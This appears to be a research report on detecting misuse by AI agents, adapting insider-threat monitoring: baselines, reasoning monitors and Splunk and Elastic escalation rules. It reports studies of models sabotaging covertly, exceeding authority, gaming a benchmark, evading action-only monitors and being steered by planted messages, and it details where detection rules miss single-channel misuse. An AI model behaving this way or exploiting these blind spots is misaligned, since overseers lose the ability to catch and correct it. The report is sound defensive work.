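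One possible warning sign is a mismatch between what an agent does and the task it has been given. Checking for this requires no theory of motive, so it works whether the agent is misaligned, malfunctioning or manipulated. For example, if an agent is working on a ticket about one customer, a read of any other customer's record is unexplained. Suppose that eight of the agent's 400 daily reads are normally unexplained, because some customers have duplicate accounts or share a household. If 300 are unexplained one day, something has changed, but a detector that only counts reads would miss it because the total is still 400.

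Checking an agent's actions against its task works less well when the task is vague. An instruction to tidy up duplicate customer records would justify opening almost anything. The check can also miss misuse by agents that fixate on their task, because their actions do serve it. The assistant that altered the gym's booking system got its user the desired classes, so a check against the goal alone would have passed it. The company therefore has to record which methods the agent may use as well as its goal. It should also use the customer account attached to the ticket, rather than the text of the message, to work out which records the agent is expected to read. Otherwise, an instruction planted in the message could justify the reads it caused.

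Another possible sign is exposure to manipulated input, as in Microsoft's "risky prompts" trigger. Software scans the text that reaches an agent and flags what looks like an attempt to steer it. The nearest human equivalent is what Shaw and Sellers call social-network risk, meaning contact with people who may want to recruit the employee. Most such contact, whether with an agent or an employee, doesn't lead to misuse. A support agent reads messages from strangers all day. If the scanner flags 100 of them in a month and the agent obeys one, 99 of the 100 investigations would be wasted if every flag were investigated.

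A flagged message becomes much more informative if a run of unexplained reads follows it in the same session. The message arrives through the ticket system and the reads appear in the database log, so the company has signals on two channels. This helps only with manipulated agents, because a misaligned or malfunctioning agent may never receive a suspicious message.

An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of its motive. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and a monitor, often another AI model, can read it. In Lynch and colleagues' main sabotage transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, before it changed anything, that cancelling the job openly would alert the team and that it should intervene subtly. An investigator would not find such an early or explicit warning in an HR record. Reasoning can also point to an innocent explanation. If the support agent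 has written that it is looking up everyone with the customer's surname, the investigator can find a likely cause within minutes.

Lynch and colleagues still treat such reasoning cautiously, because it can leave out what drove an action. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. These findings are about capability and don't establish how often models would do either unprompted.

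A company can't safely rely on watching actions alone. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. For now, a company should probably keep reading the reasoning and investigate when it is alarming, but harmless-looking reasoning shouldn't cancel a signal from the database.

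Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*, adds "crime scripts" to the path, the patterns of steps that accompany insider acts. This part of the human theory may transfer best to agents, since a sequence such as reading, collecting and sending leaves the same kind of trace whatever caused it. Crime scripts help little with the support agent, whose misuse is one step repeated thousands of times.

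### Fewer independent signals

The clerk who copies a client list before joining a competitor may leave traces of the theft only in the customer database. But the clerk has also resigned, and the HR system records the date, which serves as a second signal. Suppose the database detector catches 80% of such thefts, and 56% of them happen within a month of departure, as in CERT's cases. If the HR system has the date by then and the two signals are independent, a rule that requires both catches about 45% of the thefts. That recall is poor, but the same rule would catch nothing without an HR signal, and the support agent doesn't produce one. HR data partly protects a company against people who misuse a single system, which may be why the weakness of a multi-signal threshold is easier to overlook when all the insiders are human.

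Some of the lost signals are available again when a person is directing the agent. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing his start-up asked GPT-5.5 to clean up a list of assets, and it removed a $35,000 payment to him. The motive was the founder's, so any record that might have revealed it would have been about him. If a departing employee asks the support agent for the client list, a company that logs whom the agent is acting for can link the agent's reads to that employee's resignation date. This doesn't help when the agent acts on its own or on a stranger's instructions.

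A company might try to satisfy a count gate by running more detectors on the database log, such as one for total reads, one for unexplained reads and one for reads of sensitive records. The gate might count these as three kinds of signal, and the support agent's case could then reach an investigator. But all three detectors measure the same reads, and a legitimate clean-up of old accounts could set them all off. Suppose each detector raises a false alarm on 5% of 2,000 innocent accounts. About 15 accounts would set off at least two detectors if the false alarms were independent, but 100 would if they always occurred together, which is as many as a single detector produces without a gate.

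## Building a baseline of normal behaviour for an agent

The support agent's 9,000 reads in a week come to about 1,286 a day. A detector needs a baseline to judge whether that is unusual.

Monitoring software usually compares an account with its own past activity or with its peers, the accounts that do similar work. Microsoft's trigger for an agent that is busier than usual for the day uses the agent's own past activity. The clerk who copies a client list might stand out on both comparisons, because neither that clerk nor the others have copied so many records before. A clerk in the first week of a job has no past activity, so the employer has to rely on the comparison with peers.

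Baselines have a mixed record even with people. In *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022) fitted a separate model to each of 1,000 simulated employees in a synthetic data set from CERT. Each model allowed for several kinds of normal day, such as one spent mostly on email and another mostly on files. The method caught 88% of malicious days and wrongly flagged 6.9% of innocent ones. Only 966 of the roughly 330,000 employee-days were malicious, so at those rates investigators would get about 27 false alarms for each malicious day caught.

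On the same data, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used per-account baselines to detect 89% of 70 insider cases, with 291 false alarms a day. When the highest scores were taken first and false alarms were limited to ten a day, recall fell to 53%. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to shifts in each person's normal behaviour over time, which require analysts who know the organisation to keep adjusting the models.

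### A score for the day's reads

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, give a common formula for comparing an account with its own past:

score = |x − μ| / (σ + ε)

Here x is the latest count, such as today's record reads, μ is the average of earlier counts, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how far a typical count lies from that average. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero when an account's count never varies. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so an unusually quiet day scores as highly as an unusually busy one.

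The mean is a moving average, which the software updates after each count:

new μ = α × x + (1 − α) × old μ

Kausar and colleagues set the smoothing factor, α, to 0.08, so the latest count makes up 8% of the new mean and each count's weight shrinks as it ages. They also cap the score at 6 to limit the effect of isolated spikes. They tested the formula on simulated employees using short time steps, but it works equally well with day-long steps.

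Suppose the support agent handles about 400 tickets a day and reads one record for each, with a mean of 400 reads a day and a standard deviation of 40. The detector emits a signal when the score passes 3. A day with 430 reads scores 30/40, or about 0.8. A day with 1,286 reads scores 886/40, or about 22 before the cap, so the detector catches the misuse.

Suppose the company launches a product and the number of tickets doubles. The agent now needs to read 800 records a day, which scores 10. If the standard deviation stays at 40, the false alarm recurs for 15 days before the moving average catches up. The average also adapts to real misuse, which is more dangerous. If the agent reads 1,286 records a day and nobody acts on the signals, they stop after 24 days because the misuse has become the baseline. The software should therefore stop updating the mean while a signal awaits review.

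The obvious way to adjust for changing demand is to divide reads by tickets. Suppose the agent averages 1.00 reads per ticket, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows both scores, uncapped, for several kinds of day.

| What happened | Tickets | Reads | Score for reads | Score for reads per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 420 | 430 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Misuse | 400 | 1,286 | 22 | 44 |
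| Ticket volume doubles | 800 | 800 | 10 | 0 |
| New model opens three records per ticket | 400 | 1,200 | 20 | 40 |
| New model needs a record for only half the tickets | 400 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| The same new model also reads 200 records without cause | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by tickets corrects for changes in demand but not for a model update. A new version that opens each customer's profile, orders and invoices looks almost as alarming as the misuse. The last row is worse, because the new version does its work with fewer reads and its needless reads cancel out that reduction, so both scores are zero.

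### Updates that change an agent overnight

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing risk in AI agents, warns that comparing a new model version with the old baseline produces either false alarms or "a false sense of coverage". It recommends suspending the agent, discarding the baseline, building a new one from a validation run, and reinstating the agent only if it passes.

For the support agent, the company could run last month's tickets through the new version on a copy of the database, which might keep the suspension to a few hours. Changes to the agent's standing instructions need the same treatment, since a new line about checking for duplicate accounts could change which records it reads as much as a new model would. But a rebuilt baseline records only what the new version does, so if that version opens records that no ticket calls for, it will probably do so in the validation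 run too, and those reads will count as normal unless somebody checks them against the tickets.

A company can restart its baseline only if it knows the model has been updated, and there is some evidence that models change without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The developer can release an updated version under the same name.

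Asking for a dated model version may not be enough to keep the model unchanged. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in an identical experiment in May and June 2026. The paper attributes the reversal to a silent update. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one case with eight runs in each month.

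*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives a weaker example, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. A single failure could be ordinary variation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a model gave different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they repeated their questions. These studies mostly examined answers rather than tool calls, so they don't show how much an agent's reading of records would change.

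A company could look for silent updates by giving the support agent the same invented tickets every morning. Customer demand can't affect the number of reads on those tickets, so a lasting jump would suggest that the agent had changed.

### Short sessions and mixed work

Baselines also need history. Canale's detectors had a 12-hour warm-up in most runs and 30 days on the CERT data, and Bertrand and colleagues had records from 502 days. The support agent, however, may start a new session for each ticket and finish within minutes, after one read and one reply, and any sub-agent it passes work to may run only once. Such sessions are too short to have baselines of their own.

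The company can instead pool the sessions under something that lasts, such as the agent's entry in the registry. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends learning a baseline for each deployment from its mix of tools and the rate, arguments and cost of its calls. At 400 sessions a day, the support agent would have 2,800 on record after a week.

Pooling works badly when the sessions involve different jobs. Suppose the agent spends one day in ten cleaning up duplicate accounts, which takes 3,400 reads, and the other nine answering tickets. Its daily mean is 700 reads, with a standard deviation of about 900. If it reads 1,286 records on a ticket day, it scores less than 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 22 when the baseline covered only tickets.

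Employees have mixed jobs too, which is why Bertrand and colleagues allowed several kinds of normal day. But an employee's work usually changes over days or months, while an agent can switch from tickets to account clean-up and back within an hour. A daily total would combine the two tasks even if the company kept a separate baseline for each weekday.

### Peers that share a fault

When an agent has no useful history, a company may want to compare it with its peers, as it would a new clerk. Suppose it runs twenty copies of the support agent, each with its own tickets. If a planted message makes one copy read 1,286 records while the others read about 400, that copy stands out. If a fault in the model makes all twenty read about 1,286, the group's mean is also about 1,286 and every copy scores close to zero. Copies of one model can go wrong together in a way that human clerks seldom do. In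 the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents joined the attack, so each one had many peers that were also misbehaving.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how consistently a model repeats a fault. It measured how often agents exceeded their authority in tasks that required several tool calls, running each task four times. Among tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. The lowest possible figure is 25%, because a task counts if the agent oversteps in one of the four runs. Llama-4-Maverick was an exception at about 44%, but it rarely completed its tasks. These were repeat runs of the same tasks, and copies handling different customer tickets would probably vary more. Even so, it would be unwise to treat twenty copies of a model as twenty independent samples of normal behaviour.

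Peer comparison can even suppress a signal that another detector has raised. Kausar and colleagues use it to reduce false alarms by scoring a user's data exports only if they differ markedly from those of others in the same role. This makes sense for a payroll team whose members all export large files at the end of every month, but it would discard the evidence of a fault shared by the twenty copies.

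Comparing the whole group with its own past would help if the fault began after the company built its baseline. If the model had the fault from its first day, the fault would not look unusual compared with either the group's past or its other members.

The baseline for an agent could come from agents running a different model. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and shows a human reviewer the actions that are unusually common in one of them. On the programming benchmark Commit0, the tool revealed that MiniMax-M2.5 was finding the original code in the project's history and copying it. After the maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers estimate that finding a first confirmed problem took 6 to 23 times less effort with the tool than by reading actions at random.

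Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that a very rare one may not form a visible cluster. For the support agent, this suggests running a sample of tickets through another developer's model and looking at records that only one of the two opens. The two models could still share a fault, and some differences will be harmless.

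### How regular a narrow agent can be

These problems are less serious for an agent with one narrow job, which may behave more regularly than any employee. It doesn't go on holiday, cover for a sick colleague or get promoted, and if it only answers tickets, its sessions should be similar. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post on the security company Splunk's blog, Sharad is optimistic about agents in general, claiming that security teams can reuse their existing behavioural analytics and have "no new discipline to invent". The post promotes Splunk's training sessions and gives no detection rates. Sharad also concedes that judging agents by human standards could produce a flood of false positives, while judging them by the standards for ordinary automation could miss the anomaly.

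*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for the optimistic view. It studies an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that files purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. The method uses only the log of tool calls, so it needs no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning. It learns which calls normally follow which and under what conditions, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and flags runs that break the order or the conditions. A language model writes and checks the conditions. The results below are for DeepSeek-V3; with the weakest model tested, recall on purchase requests was only 71%.

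Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, aimed to build a detector that works across many kinds of agent. They turned each run into a graph of its steps and the links between them, trained the detector on 4,494 normal runs, and represented normal behaviour as 150 typical patterns. The detector classifies a run as anomalous if it is too far from all of these patterns. They tested it on 562 other normal runs and 808 anomalous ones from three public benchmarks, and retested TraceAegis on the same data.

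| Detector and test | Recall | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 96% | About 3% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93% | About 7% |
| Skynet, all three benchmarks | 89% | 0.9% |
| TraceAegis, on the broadest of the three benchmarks | 35% | 3.4% |

Liu and colleagues report precision rather than a false-alarm rate, so the first two figures in the last column are calculated from their other scores. They also tried the method on a working system at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had deliberately disturbed. The drop to 35% seems consistent with the case for narrow agents, because a method that learns one agent's routine can learn little from a broad mixture of tasks.

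When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 150 patterns with a single one, recall fell by about a third. A single mean for everything an agent does is therefore likely to be a poor baseline, as it was for the support agent that also cleaned up accounts. Their detector did worst on misuse that resembled normal work, including instructions planted in material that the agent reads. The overall result may also overstate how well the detector works, because the normal and anomalous runs came from different benchmarks and the detector could have picked up differences between them as well as signs of misbehaviour.

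If one support agent handles 400 sessions a day, flagging 3% of normal runs produces 12 false alarms a day, and flagging 0.9% produces three or four. *OpenClawBench* (2026) tested a detector on runs by six open-weight models. The detector flagged 18.2% of cases, but only 14.8% were labelled anomalous, so nearly one in five flags, at a minimum, must have been wrong. Research on agent logs is also new. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), reviews 90 core studies, all published since 2024, and only some of them concern anomaly detection.

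### A baseline for the task

Even a narrow agent's baseline improves when it accounts for the assigned task. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first treated abnormal agent runs as simple statistical outliers. This failed, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect) below 0.70, because averaging the steps of a run hid the unusual ones. Comparing each run with its task raised the score to about 0.82, but this version still transferred poorly between log formats and ignored the order of steps.

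The support agent's company can make a similar comparison by scoring the share of reads that the ticket doesn't explain, which is normally 2% with a standard deviation of, say, 0.7 percentage points. If ticket volume doubles and 16 of 800 reads are unexplained, the share is still 2% and the score is zero. A new model that opens three records per ticket doesn't cause an alarm either, as long as the extra records belong to the right customer. In the last row of the first table, where both earlier scores were zero, about half the reads are unexplained, so this score is around 70.

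This baseline is close to a rule that someone who understands the job could write by hand. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered anomaly detection the most practical way to spot AI systems that have escaped human control. They also called its record in cybersecurity mixed, and said that hand-written patterns of known threats had worked better. For a narrow agent, the company can use a hand-written rule to decide which reads to count and the baseline to decide how many are too many.

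Where no ticket is available, the time of day may be a partial substitute. Canale simulated the systems of a large technology company and included 39 bulk data movements that appeared in only one log. No detection system with a manageable number of false alarms found any of them. Canale then added a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day, and a similar one for data transfers between sites. With these baselines, the recommended system found 29 of the 39, and the baselines raised no false alarms of their own.

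Baselines that ignored the hour found 24. Nightly backups caused all ten of their false alarms and made large transfers look normal at other times, so these baselines caught only two of 14 suspicious transfers between sites. Canale designed the hourly baselines after noticing the gap, and the accounts belonged to simulated services rather than AI agents. The result therefore shows that a suitable baseline can expose misuse of a single channel, but not how often it would do so for agents.

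The hourly baselines found 11 of those 14 transfers on their own but only seven inside the recommended system, because that system required a second signal before it raised an alert for a moderate spike.

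## Combining signals into an escalation rule

Security teams accept losses like the one in Canale's recommended system because real misuse is rare and they have few people to read alarms, both of which were true long before AI agents arrived.

### Why investigators want corroboration

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%, meaning about a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall to 58%. If it instead wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000, precision would be at most about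 2%. When real cases are this rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does.

These odds are per record. A team that scores whole accounts weekly has an easier job, because a misused account may leave thousands of records and the team needs to flag it only once. Axelsson accepts that his assumption of one brief trace per intrusion fits anomaly detection less well, and it doesn't fit the support agent, which makes 9,000 reads a week.

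Axelsson also looked for experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, but found none in computer security. He relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. The analyst added that the team still had to look at them.

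Much of that 99% consisted of what one interviewee called benign triggers, alarms that are technically correct but have a legitimate explanation. At one centre, a customer's sales of a piece of furniture, apparently a fold-down table, kept setting off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The support agent's clean-up of duplicate accounts would also be a benign trigger. The agent does read 3,400 records that day, so counting reads more accurately wouldn't prevent the alarm. An investigator needs some other fact to dismiss it, and the absence of a second signal is easy to check.

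In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 14.4 million alerts raised by the network monitor at a supercomputing centre in Illinois between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, about one in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks. At least 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks, and the researchers could not explain the rest. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a security team of nine.

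The alerts covered only network traffic, at a site with an unusually open network, so we can learn little about insiders from the ratio. The study also found that network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period it covered. Monitoring software often both collects signals from more channels and requires those channels to agree, but this finding is a good reason only for collecting the signals.

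Yang and colleagues describe an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which 18 security staff complained about the volume of alerts but were not worried about false positives. People in the field may disagree about how serious false positives are partly because they define them differently, since someone who considers an alert triggered by harmless activity correct will report fewer false positives.

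Investigators also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 staff at one centre judged real alarms from their own systems. They were right in 83% of cases but could almost never justify the decision correctly. Even when a correct alarm reaches the right people, they may not act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody responded.

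*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A multi-signal threshold also delays action, but it may require a kind of signal that the support agent never produces.

### Splunk's two default rules

Splunk Enterprise Security, a SIEM product, offers both forms of multi-signal threshold. Its detectors can write "intermediate findings", each with risk points, to a shared index. Splunk says these findings do not appear in the analysts' queue. Other rules read the index and create a case when the findings about one user or machine together meet a threshold. Splunk lists insider threats among the hard problems this method suits.

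The default score threshold adds up the points recorded against an account over 24 hours and escalates when the total exceeds 100. The default count gate looks back seven days and uses ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, which groups specific techniques under broader tactics such as privilege escalation (gaining more access rights). In Splunk's published search code, the gate escalates when an account's findings cover at least three tactics and come from at least four sources.

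The escalation rule's four "sources" are detection rules, not log systems, although in Splunk's software "source" usually means the file or stream that a log entry came from. Splunk's documentation for version 8.6 uses the phrase "distinct detections", and the example search in Splunk's *Generate risk notables using risk incident rules* extracts the detection rule's name from the source field. Four detectors that all monitor the customer database would therefore meet this half of the condition. They would probably fail the other half, because reading too many records is one tactic however many detectors flag it.

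A separate alert on Splunk's list does count data sources, and requires three different ones for the same machine within three days. A company has to read the search code to find out whether its own rule counts detectors or data sources, because the descriptions are unreliable. In one description the number of tactics must exceed three, but the code accepts three. In the version 8.6 description the number of detections must exceed four, but the code accepts four.

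Both defaults appear to remain in the current product. The version 8.6 documentation lists them as enabled, alongside newer variants that group findings and are disabled. Splunk (2026) released version 8.8.0 on 4 November with new detectors for insiders who take data out of the company, and the release notes mention no change to either default.

Whether the support agent's reads exceed the 100-point limit depends on how many points the detector is worth and how often it runs, which have little to do with the reads themselves. Splunk's *Implementing risk-based alerting* suggests giving every detector the same value, such as 10, when a company has no reason to do otherwise. If the detector for database reads is worth 10 points and runs once a day, the agent collects 10 points in any 24 hours, well below the limit. If the detector runs every hour and fires in 11 of those hours, the agent collects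 110 points for reading the same 1,286 records, and the case escalates.

Splunk suggests a longer window to catch slow attacks. With the daily detector and a two-week window, the total would reach 110 on the eleventh day, after about 14,000 reads. A company can also raise the points for certain accounts, and Splunk gives the example of multiplying an administrator's points by 1.5. If the company did this for agents with access to every customer, seven hourly signals would be enough.

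Other adjustments make it harder for a single detector to trigger escalation. Splunk's *Prioritizing threat objects over risk objects in risk incident rules* advises reducing the weight of rules that generate excessive alerts. Splunk's *threat object prevalence* contains a search that limits a detector's total for any one object to twice its highest single score. This presumably stops a noisy detector from driving up the account's score by itself, but it would also hold the support agent at 20 points no matter how many hours the reads continued. With that cap, a detector's highest single score has to be more than 50 points for it to escalate a case alone.

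The agent's account may not even have a point total, because the example search that shows what "source" means drops any account on a list of system and service users before adding up the points. This is a sensible way to cut noise from a script that copies tickets overnight. But if the support agent shares the script's account, the company has also exempted the agent from the rule, probably without anyone deciding to.

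### Rules that count systems

A rule from the security company Elastic, *Alerts From Multiple Integrations by User Name* (2025), comes closer to counting channels. It looks for alerts about one user from at least two integrations, which are connectors that each bring in logs from a particular product. The alerts must also fall into at least two event categories, and they must either have different risk scores or include at least one rated high or critical. The September 2026 version runs every 30 minutes and checks the previous 60 minutes.

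Under this rule, a critical alert about the customer database does not trigger an escalation unless another product raises an alert about the same user within the hour. The rule also excludes alerts from machine-learning detectors, so if the company had used one to build the support agent's baseline, an alert from that detector and one from another product would still not trigger an escalation. The rule also ignores a few built-in system accounts, including the unrestricted root account on Linux, under which a company might carelessly run an agent.

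Elastic describes the rule as a way to find users whose accounts are probably compromised. It suits that purpose because an intruder with a stolen password usually has to log in from somewhere new, look around and move between systems. Analysts also use the rule to set priorities, not to hide alerts that don't meet it. A lone database alert stays on the list, whereas Splunk keeps an intermediate finding out of the queue. The difference may be slight in a centre that receives thousands of alerts a day.

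A second Elastic rule, *Alerts in Different ATT&CK Tactics by Host* (2025), requires alerts that span three tactics on one machine within eight hours. The alerts must also come from two separate detection rules because, according to a comment in the code, one detection rule can carry several tactic labels and would otherwise satisfy the condition by itself.

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has a machine-learning feature called Fusion, which is on by default and looks for combinations of mostly low-severity alerts. Microsoft says that every Fusion incident comprises at least two alerts or activities. In an example Microsoft gave in 2021, a mass download by one user and a sign-in from an internet address that a firewall had blocked are each merely suspicious, but together they are a strong sign that someone has taken over the account and is removing data. The support agent could make the same download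 after signing in from its usual server, so there would be no suspicious sign-in to combine with the download.

### Too few kinds or too few points

A count gate and a score threshold can both miss the support agent's misuse. A count gate that requires signals from two channels never escalates misuse that appears in only one, however much evidence the database log contains. A score threshold misses the case only if the total score is too low, so one severe signal, or a moderate one that repeats, can still trigger escalation.

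The table applies three of the rules above to several patterns of evidence. It assumes that Splunk's total has no cap, that the alerts are severe enough for Elastic to count, and that at least one alert in the last row is rated high.

| Evidence about one agent | Splunk, more than 100 points in 24 hours | Splunk, three tactics and four detections in seven days | Elastic, two integrations in an hour |
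|---|---|---|---|
| One database signal worth 120 points | Escalates | Misses | Misses |
| A 10-point database signal every hour for a day | Escalates, at 240 points | Misses | Misses |
| A 10-point database signal once a day | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Four database detectors fire once each, at 30 points, all for the same tactic | Escalates, at 120 points | Misses | Misses |
| Four detectors on three channels fire within an hour, at 10 points each, covering three tactics | Misses, at 40 points | Escalates | Escalates |

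Count gates are designed to catch the case in the last row, which the score threshold misses. Running both kinds of rule therefore covers more cases than running either alone. If a company keeps both Splunk defaults, single-channel misuse can reach an investigator, but how much of it does depends on point values that the company may have set before it had any agents.

An incident that Yang and colleagues reconstructed shows how much evidence one channel can hold. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server at the supercomputing centre at 03:42. Over the next three and a half hours the server set off 1,100 network alerts, mostly for attempts to log in to machines elsewhere, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours. An analyst noticed and cut the server off at 07:11. Host-based tools may also have raised alerts, but the researchers did not have that data. If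 those tools raised none, a gate that counted log systems would have counted only one channel and stayed closed, while a gate that counted detection rules might have opened, since the network alerts were of several kinds.

Splunk also lets a company exempt a particular detector from the combination rules. Whoever configures the detector can have it create a full finding, which goes straight to the analysts' queue, instead of an intermediate one. Analysts can then see a signal about the customer database without waiting for a second one, but the company has to decide that this detector warrants the exception and then deal with all of its false alarms.

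### A worked case with five channels

How much a count gate gains and loses can be calculated. Suppose a company watches n channels, and each produces a signal in a given week with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of them do so is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j channels produce a signal.

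If five channels each have a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.02, the probability that a clean agent triggers no signals in a week is 0.98^5, or 0.904. A rule that requires one signal therefore flags about 96 of every 1,000 clean agents. The probability of exactly one signal is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4, or 0.092, which leaves a probability of 0.004 for two or more. A rule that requires two signals therefore flags only about four clean agents in every 1,000, which is a good reason for investigators to prefer it.

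Suppose the detector on a misused channel fires with probability 0.8, while the other channels produce false alarms at the usual rate. When misuse touches only the database, the one-signal rule misses it only if that detector fails and the other four raise no false alarms. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.98^4, or 0.18, so the rule catches 82% of such misuse. The two-signal rule catches it if the database detector fires and at least one of the other four raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.98^4), or 0.062. It can also be triggered by two false alarms on the other channels, but this adds very little, so the rule catches about 6% in total.

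| Signals required | Clean agents flagged per 1,000 | Caught, misuse on one channel | Caught, misuse on two channels | Caught, misuse on three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96 | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 4 | 6% | 66% | 90% |
| Three | 0.08 | 0.2% | 4% | 53% |

Recall drops sharply when the rule requires more signals than the misuse has channels. For misuse on three channels, requiring a second signal looks well worth it, because it removes 96% of the false alarms and lowers recall only from 99% to 90%. A company that tested its rule only on such cases would not discover the results shown in the third column.

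The two-signal rule catches that 6% of single-channel misuse only because an unrelated false alarm happens to arrive in the same week. If the company's detectors were twice as noisy, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04, the rule would catch 12%, but it would also flag 15 clean agents per 1,000. At the 6% rate, if alarms were independent from week to week, the support agent's case would take 16 weeks on average to reach an investigator, by which time the agent would have read 144,000 records.

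Precision depends on the base rate, b, as well as on recall, R, and the false-alarm rate of the whole rule, F:

precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

| Rule and type of misuse | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | Precision at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, misuse on one channel | 0.8% | 31% |
| Two signals, misuse on one channel | 1.6% | 46% |
| One signal, misuse on three channels | 1.0% | 35% |
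| Two signals, misuse on three channels | 19% | 92% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a company with 1,000 agents has one misused agent in a typical week. The one-signal rule sends investigators about 97 cases, of which on average fewer than one is real. This is Axelsson's argument applied to accounts, and a small team probably couldn't sustain that workload. At 5%, there are 50 misused agents. If each misuses one channel, the one-signal rule finds 41 of them among about 132 cases, while the two-signal rule finds three among seven. With misuse that serious, the company would surely want the longer list.

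A base rate of 5% is more plausible for agents than for employees, because one faulty model update can change many agents overnight. A threshold that suits ordinary weeks could therefore be badly wrong in the week after an update.

For misuse on one channel, the two-signal rule has the better precision at both base rates, even though it misses 94% of the cases. If a team judges its rule by precision, the share of escalated cases that prove real, requiring a second signal will look like an improvement because precision doesn't count missed cases.

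### When channels move together

The calculation assumes that channels raise false alarms independently, but real channels often don't. A product launch brings the support agent more tickets, more reads and more email in the same week. Suppose each channel's false-alarm rate is still 0.02, but half of its false alarms come from shared events that set off all five channels at once. The two-signal rule then flags 11 clean agents per 1,000 instead of four, and the one-signal rule flags 59 instead of 96. For misuse on three channels at a base rate of 0.1%, the two-signal rule's precision drops from 19% to about 8%.

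A second signal adds less evidence in this case because it often repeats the first, as it did with the three detectors on the database log. Averages also don't show when such alarms arrive together. A launch that affects every agent at once might give investigators no extra cases for a year or two and then one for every agent in the company.

When false alarms cluster, the two-signal rule's recall for single-channel misuse falls from 6% to 4%. The rule catches this misuse only when another channel raises a false alarm in the same week, and clustering leaves fewer weeks with a false alarm.

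Detectors can also fail together. Three detectors might all rely on baselines that the company built while the agent was already misbehaving, so they either all catch the misuse or all miss it. If each still catches 80% of cases, the two-signal rule catches 80% of misuse on three channels, down from 90%, and the one-signal rule catches 81%, down from 99%. A company can't tell from each detector's error rate how correlated the detectors are, so it has to check how often they have fired in the same week for agents that turned out to be clean.

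### Sums and maxima

A count gate uses only whether each detector fired. A rule could instead use each channel's score, the number of standard deviations it is from its baseline, and either add the scores or take the largest. In statistical work on combining tests, adding generally works better when the evidence is spread thinly over many channels, and taking the largest works better when it is concentrated in one.

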